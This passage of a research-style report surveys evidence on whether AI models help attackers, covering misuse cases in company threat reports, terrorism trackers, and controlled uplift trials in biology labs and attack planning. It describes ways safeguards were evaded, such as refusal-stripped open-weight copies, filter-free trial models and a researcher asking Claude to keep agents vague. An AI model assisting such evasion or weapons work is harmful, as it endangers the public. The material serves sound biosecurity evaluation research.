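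Users' skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. The riskiest users stood out by what they asked for. Two-thirds of all users had the model help them write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, and that group had the highest average scores. Criminals could buy ready-made malware long before modern AI, so the baseline is already high for much of the common use. Using the model to move through a network replaces a skilled human operator, who is harder to get than malware.

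The rise from 33% to 56% probably overstates the change among hackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of it, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The score also measures what Claude contributed without subtracting what another tool would have done.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has wider coverage because it draws on both the use of Gemini and break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigates for victims. Investigators in a victim's network may find traces of any model, including those that no company monitors. In May, the group described attackers shifting from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. Two companies with different sources agree on this trend, so it is unlikely to be only a product of how Anthropic selects its cases.

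### Five cases from biology

The September report also contains five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence. It withholds the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

Three cases involved viruses. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make chikungunya, a virus carried by mosquitoes, spread more easily and escape immunity. The work was planned at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this person to Anthropic's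 weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In the third case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

The other two scientists worked on venoms and toxins, research that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Both belonged to state-supported programmes, and one told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. The filters hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were trained scientists studying new compounds.

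The people in all five cases fit the description of experts who are few but close to success. They had training and institutional support, and Claude mostly saved them time on planning, analysis and writing. The chikungunya case gives a rough idea of what would have happened without Claude, because the research continued after Anthropic blocked the application and banned the accounts. The comparison is imperfect because Claude later helped edit the results and the platform had begun sending sensitive questions to other companies' models.

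The five cases are weak evidence of how common dangerous work is. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude.

### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tracks publicly known cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant. The Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, reported that by July 2026 the tracker held more than 30 cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. An article in *Small Wars Journal* also describes a notable rise during 2025 in plots in which people used freely available AI for research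 and planning.

The deaths show how serious the attacks were, but they cannot be read as deaths that AI caused. If an attacker asked a chatbot to compare possible targets and then drove a car into a crowd, everyone killed would count towards the total, even if ten minutes with a search engine would have led to the same choice of target. The total doesn't address a question raised by an analyst quoted by the German broadcaster DW: did the AI provide information that the person could not have obtained otherwise?

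To answer that question, investigators would have to ask of each case what the attacker tried first, what the model added, and whether the plan depended on it. Court records sometimes contain a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, which would show what the model added and perhaps what the attacker tried first. Investigators would still have to judge whether the plan would have gone ahead without the model.

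### Attackers who leave no record

Company reports and public trackers cover only people who were noticed. A company sees only its own service, and a case usually becomes public only after an attack or an arrest. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer appears in neither unless the police later find the machine. One group in Anthropic's report was building software to plan attacks on air defences. It connected the software to a model on its own internal network while also using Claude. Anthropic could describe that second model only because the group mentioned it in work Anthropic could see.

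Capable attackers are probably the most under-represented in the available evidence. RAND's experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state cyberattacks they knew of had never become public. In biology, Anthropic observes that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because careful ones present their work as ordinary science. Scientists in a weapons programme may not know its purpose. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

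The records also lag behind the models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. A developer can use such records to learn which kinds of attacker exist and what they want from AI, but not to estimate the number of attempts or the chance of success, because nobody knows what fraction of attackers the records contain.

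### Would terrorists bother with AI?

Terrorism researchers are often more sceptical than AI researchers about how much AI helps terrorists. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) ask what AI tools let terrorists do in practice rather than in principle. They accept that language models make propaganda and some planning more efficient, but find little evidence that the models greatly increase terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. They think worst-case speculation has shaped much of the discussion. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple and familiar tools.

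Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks reported by EU countries in 2025 and finds that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods. Someone planning a knife attack needs little technical help. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington research institute CSIS similarly expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of technology, think AI makes the more likely kinds of terrorist activity only moderately worse, but warn that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects.

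The sceptics' description of what terrorists like also fits a privately run AI model rather well. Apart from the largest, open-weight models are cheap to run, answer questions in plain language and adapt to many tasks. People already share copies with the refusals removed, and such copies complied with almost every harmful request in Tech Against Terrorism's tests.

This reply is convincing that terrorists will adopt AI, as many already seem to be doing, but it doesn't show that they will achieve more with it. A group can use a private model every day for translation and propaganda and still carry out the same attacks as before.

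Attackers' past choices are also a weaker guide to whether they would use weapons that very few people could make. Terrorists may have chosen simple methods because complicated ones kept failing, and if so, a model that made the complicated ones work would change their choice. Many biosecurity specialists doubt that a model could do this, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot get from a text. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes how much of an obstacle this is, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without an expert's training, but it is a single case from chemistry and weak evidence of how many novices could do the same with a virus.

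## What have laboratory trials with novices found?

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe its design and results. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

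### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so they were not typical members of the public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and AI models. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for hourly pay and a bonus on finishing.

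The five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants could attempt three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus. The fifth task was measuring RNA. For safety, the researchers used a harmless virus and had participants do the tasks as separate exercises.

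Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts, and a list of available materials that included some they did not need.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got new models as the companies released them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial therefore tested what AI could do for someone who had got past the filters or had an open-weight model of similar ability.

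### Keeping AI out of the control group

Because the control group had only the internet, the trial used a pre-AI baseline and measured what AI as a whole added.

If people in the control group had secretly used chatbots, the difference between the two groups would have shrunk. The researchers therefore supplied the laptops and phones that participants used, and blocked all known AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI-written answers above search results. Participants could read forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask an outsider for help. The two groups worked in separate rooms.

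The researchers also banned study outside the sessions, which is harder to enforce. In a survey of the control group, 65 people said they had never used an AI tool during the study, four said they had used one once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out those four did not change the conclusions. If others used AI at home and did not admit it, the trial would have underestimated uplift, though probably not by much unless many did.

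All participants took the same four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to groups. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Results

Nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
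| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better. The interval gives the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and every interval in the table includes 1.

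The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without) and statistically significant. However, Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would be significant by chance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

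AI seems to have helped people get started. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Someone who never begins a task also misses all its later steps, so an early lead carries through to them.

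Participants in both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

The trial's main result leaves open whether AI helps novices. A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap like the one observed if the true effect were zero. If chance would often do so, the researchers have failed to rule out zero, but they may also have failed to rule out a large effect. The interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

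So few people succeeded that if two more in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control group's. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also says that one or two lucky participants could reverse the result.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, p₀ without AI and p₁ with it:

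n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 320 people per group, and the trial had about 76. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and replaces 1.96 with 1.64, but that would still require about 250 people per group. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

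The trial was less able to detect a difference between the groups than the researchers had planned, because the tasks turned out to be much harder than they and most outside forecasters expected. From pilot work, they had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

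The trial is evidence against an effect as large as the one the researchers had planned for. Allowing for chance, the true completion rate for novices like these, with these models and eight weeks, was probably below 13% even with AI. But the trial would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the completion rate, which could still matter a great deal if many people made the attempt.

The control group's success rate also measures p₀, the chance of success without AI, which researchers had disagreed about for years. Five of the 76 people succeeded, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. It applies to people who already had a laboratory and materials and didn't need to hide their work. A real attacker would have to get the laboratory and materials and keep the work hidden, but could also take longer than eight weeks.

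### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the result for each task to inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

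This is the best single estimate of uplift from the trial, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. It also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough that results on one are informative about the others. In the raw results, AI users did somewhat better at cell culture and slightly worse at cloning, so an average may hide a real difference between tasks.

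For all three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 once for each task would wrongly suggest nearly a threefold increase. Multiplying fails partly because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others. The control group's success rates for the three tasks multiply to 1.2%, or about one person in 76, yet five people completed all three. Part of the gap arises because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, but allowing for that raises the expected number only to about two. This supports the suspicion that models of an attack as a chain of independent steps underestimate weak actors.

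### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller trial of the same kind. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and each person could try twice.

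On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the control group finished. After two attempts, four in the AI group and three in the control group had finished. When the researchers tested the samples for the protein, they found it in three from the AI group and two from the control group.

These numbers are much too small to show uplift. An odd number of people finished, so one group had to have more finishers than the other, and it would have been the AI group half the time even if AI had made no difference. The researchers also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which would tend to narrow any gap. They present the study as a pilot and do not claim a statistically significant result.

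The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used AI. An early version of the study used a ChatGPT model that took video input and replied by voice. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting, and the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 model seemed to solve these problems, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

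Most of the control group completed the task, so AI had little room to improve the success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise future researchers to choose tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. The Active Site trial shows the risk of this advice. Such tasks work well if AI has a large effect. If nobody could do a task without AI and 40% could with it, about 15 people in each group would be enough. But if AI doubles a very low success rate, almost everyone in both groups still fails, and the trial has to be very large to detect the difference. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes only about 80 people in each group, so a task of medium difficulty is safer when nobody knows how large the effect will be.

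They also suggest letting people attempt each part of a procedure even if they failed the part before. This shows which parts AI helps with, and an early mistake doesn't prevent researchers from collecting data on a participant's later work. Active Site did this only partly, because participants could work on cloning whatever happened in their other core tasks but couldn't work on virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture.

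### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

Novices may have failed even with AI because they lacked hands-on practice, in which case improving the written advice would not help them much. But if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, better models should help a lot.

Romero-Severson and colleagues favour the first explanation, writing that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. The popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial fits this view, since video can show better than text how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is only indirect evidence about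 novices, because trained scientists already know much of what a beginner would ask.

The main evidence for the second explanation is a November 2026 reanalysis of the Active Site data by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* examines the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on the cloning task, the only one of the five in which the AI group had the lower success rate. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. They could do this entirely at a computer, so a language model ought to be most useful at this stage.

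In the original paper, most people with AI seemed to manage this part of the task. Of the 77 in that group, 60 asked for materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, which suggested that most of the failures happened during the lab work.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for a range of materials that happened to include the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people used in their last attempt and found that 33 had chosen the right materials, but four of those had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Since 12 of them did, the success rate in the practical work could be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count of 56.

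Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices often do not know which details to include, and a model that gives good answers only to well-informed questions is of limited use to them.

The 41% is probably an overestimate. In the recount, everyone who succeeded counts as having made the right choices, but someone who chose correctly at first, failed at the lab work and then switched to the wrong materials counts as having chosen wrongly. People who chose well may also have been more careful or more able in general, in which case the others would have done worse than them at the lab work even with perfect advice.

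If we generously assume that all 60 people who asked for materials had made the right choices and that 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task. That is roughly a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group, and would be substantial uplift on this one task. The effect on the core sequence would be smaller, because even in the AI group only 18% of people succeeded at producing the virus.

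It is also hard to tell how much of the failure AI caused. Fourteen people in the control group completed the cloning task without advice from a model, and the rest of that group may have made the wrong choices as often as the participants who had AI. Measuring how much bad advice hurt performance requires the same recount for both groups. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups asked for the right materials at similar rates, but they used the loose count that the notebooks later undermined.

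### How hard is laboratory skill to learn?

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that people who call hands-on skill a barrier are grouping together abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. It estimates that a novice needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn basic manual techniques, and weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures. Its estimates rise to months to years for learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, and years for learning to diagnose failures that nobody has written about.

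On this view, it matters which of these abilities an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to biological misuse require only the basic ones. They point out that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. They also note that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

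These examples show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had advantages that a lone attacker would lack, such as teachers, working equipment and classmates who had already made the same mistakes. The cell culture result in the Active Site trial is better evidence, because those participants had no teacher. The researchers had expected the task to be hard for novices, since people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More than half of the control group managed it with the internet alone. However, nearly nine in ten of that group failed to produce the virus, even though it was a harmless one.

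Tests of models on their own suggest that AI still has trouble with harder judgements. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues based these criteria on what each laboratory decided, though a laboratory's decision is not always the only reasonable one. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but they often failed to apply it without the hint. This weakness matters less for someone following an established procedure than for someone developing a new one.

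In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test closer to routine work, with 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Both tests can show whether a model's advice has improved, but not what happens when a beginner tries to follow it.

Nobody has shown whether novices with consistently correct advice would succeed, because the novices in the Active Site trial often did not get correct advice. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using that year's models, although Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial.

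Adding a third group to a repeat trial would help separate the explanations. This group would get a correct written plan from an expert, with all the preparatory choices made, but no help at the bench. If most of them still failed, hands-on skill would be the main barrier and better advice from AI would have limited value. If most succeeded, the protection against novices would come from the models' remaining errors, which developers are working hard to remove for legitimate scientists.

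### Cost, timing and releases that cannot be reversed

Such trials are slow and fairly expensive. One organiser of the Active Site trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, in personal reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two well-known biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model, but within months most have become too easy.

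The organiser thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks could begin. Studies of how AI helps experts are the obvious next step, given how much experts might gain, but they will be even harder to run. Experts are more difficult to recruit, and it is not obvious how to measure success when a team is trying to create something new.

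The time trials take is a more serious problem. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A company would hardly release anything if it waited for a trial of every model, but otherwise it has to decide without the results.

The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. If novices in the laboratory gain much less than the benchmark scores suggest, as happened in 2025, evaluators can take that into account when they test the next model. Testing several models in the same trial would also save money, because most costs are fixed.

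Trials can also underestimate how much a model will eventually help people. They measure the model and the user together, and users take time to learn. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Other companies may also spend months building tools that make a model more useful. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In their data, however, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

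The six-monthly schedule depends on developers being able to respond to a trial's results. If a trial shows that a closed model helps novices more than expected, its developer can tighten the filters, and the organiser thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable where misuse is unlikely. The same post advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

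The organiser accepts that this reasoning fails for a release that nobody can undo. Open-weight releases cannot be undone, so the evidence has to come before the release. One way to get it in time would be to rely on a trial of a closed model that is at least as capable and has been available for longer. If novices gained little from the closed model with its filters off, they would probably also gain little from the open-weight model, unless someone had fine-tuned it for the purpose.

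## What have studies of planning and knowledge tasks found?

In most controlled comparisons of people with and without AI, participants answer biology questions or write a plan for a hypothetical attack instead of doing laboratory work. Experts score the responses, or researchers check them against an answer key. These studies are quicker and cheaper than laboratory trials, and they can cover weapons that would be too dangerous for participants to make.

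### RAND and OpenAI in 2024

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) had 15 small teams plan a biological attack. The participants ranged from novices to experts. RAND randomly gave some teams only the internet and others the internet plus one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts then rated how viable the plans were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between teams with and without a model. The p-value was 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher.

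Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The teams also used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help, and participants reported trouble getting around the refusals. RAND therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, so its result may not apply to an attacker who has removed the refusals from an open-weight model.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had the internet alone. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates in biology and 50 students. The experts in the GPT-4 group used a research version that did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, they scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without GPT-4. For students, the differences were 0.25 and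 0.41 points. OpenAI did not find these gains statistically significant.

If the 50 experts were split evenly, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. GPT-4 could therefore have given the experts moderate help without the study detecting it. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

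### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave eight sets of computer-based tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours. In the control condition, people could search the web without AI summaries. In the other condition, they could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

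With the models, novices' odds of answering correctly, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so they gave between three and four times as many right answers but still got more than four in five wrong.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On a test about working with human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time alone doesn't explain the result, since the novices without AI had it too and scored well below the experts. Still, experts given 90 minutes might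 have outscored the novices with AI.

Only ten people, none with a science background, answered all the questions outside the coding and design tasks. They alternated between working with and without the models, so differences in ability don't distort the comparison. Their many answers make the estimate fairly precise for this group, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

The models made no significant difference on the long virology problem, where people without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the published paper the problem was based on. The result is hard to interpret because the instructions accidentally left out a required part and some models refused to help. But if their explanation is right, much of the models' value lay in finding and explaining obscure sources, and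 someone who already had the right paper would gain less.

### People with models and models alone

The best model working alone usually did better than novices assisted by models. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The researchers asked the model each multiple-choice question once, without special prompting. Many participants would have scored higher if they had pasted the question into the best model and copied its answer.

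Participants had no way of knowing which model was best, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Most tried to check the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice often cannot tell a mistake from a correct answer that looks odd.

This gap arose because participants failed to draw out what the model could do, so the trial probably understates what more practiced users could achieve. An attacker could also avoid the problem by letting the model do the task alone. For tasks a model can complete by itself, its own score is therefore a safer guide than its users' scores, especially when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights.

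The gap is smaller when assisted novices are compared with a typical model. On the human pathogen test, they scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%. This comparison matters because an attacker, like the novices, has no answer key to help choose among models and may not pick the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, assisted novices scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have helped them.

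### Amazon's trial with 527 planners

A person can answer isolated questions correctly and still be unable to combine the answers into a plan. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested planning directly in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. Outside the nuclear group, everyone had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject.

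In one study, the first group had a search engine, and the second also had an AI model that had not yet been released. The third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a second session. This design let the researchers separate the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

The study counted uplift as material only if the model raised the same measure in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but not the science. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a trial of only one kind of help could have been misleading.

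The biology result is more informative than RAND's. The study compared 49 plans written with the model to 90 written without it, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues' correction for testing many measures reduces that chance somewhat. Because the standard for material uplift was so strict, the model may still have provided help that was real but small, or that appeared in only one of the two comparisons.

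Experts rated the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biology cases they sampled and 69% of the chemistry cases, but the study found no material uplift in either field. A model can explain a subject as well as an expert without much improving its users' plans, either because they could have found equally good explanations elsewhere or because they could not apply the model's.

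After the trial, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content filters. A repeat of the test no longer found material uplift, but this is reassuring only if the model stays closed.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic began by testing novices. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's novice trials was one reason the company decided to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

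Anthropic then ran a virology uplift trial with people who had more training. It included the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published on the model's abilities and safety tests. Ten biologists used the model and eleven had only the internet. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar trial. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus. Graders used a 96-point scale and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

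| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for a control group of six who had only the internet. The difference was statistically significant. Only a very large difference is likely to be significant in groups this small, so the model probably helped a good deal, although small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

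The control group provides a pre-AI baseline, and the group with Opus 4.6 shows what an existing model could do. Mythos Preview also did better than Opus 4.6 on average, but Anthropic describes only the improvement over the internet as significant. Differences between models are hard to interpret in trials of this size. For example, users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours.

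Even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two of the protocols had at least four. Anthropic had decided that an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures would count as notable. The model working alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, so on average their training added little to what it could write by itself.

The trial used a version of the model without safeguards, as most of Anthropic's human trials do. The public normally gets a more restricted product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply to use Mythos.

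### Can a generalist replace a specialist?

Later trials tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 described an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Pairing biologists with skilled users reduces the elicitation problem that Zhang and colleagues found.

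Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. This would happen one time in five if generalists and specialists were equally good, so it does not show that the generalists were better. The result fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the plans, which the teams finished in 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But no team worked without the model, so the study did not measure the time saved or how large the specialists' advantage would have been.

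Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Specialists still noticed technical details that the model missed. In the wider tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others built them into their plans.

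Ten biologists with Mythos Preview and five three-person teams with Mythos 5 tried to design catastrophic biological attacks, and evaluators found serious gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no control group for either exercise, so the results are evidence about whether people could produce a workable plan with these models, but not about how much the models improved their plans.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological (CB) risk, agrees that the model probably cannot replace the world-leading specialists needed for a novel weapon. It criticises the evidence for relying on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic for reporting no independent check. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two considered it comparable to a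 knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four.

### Comparing answers with a web search

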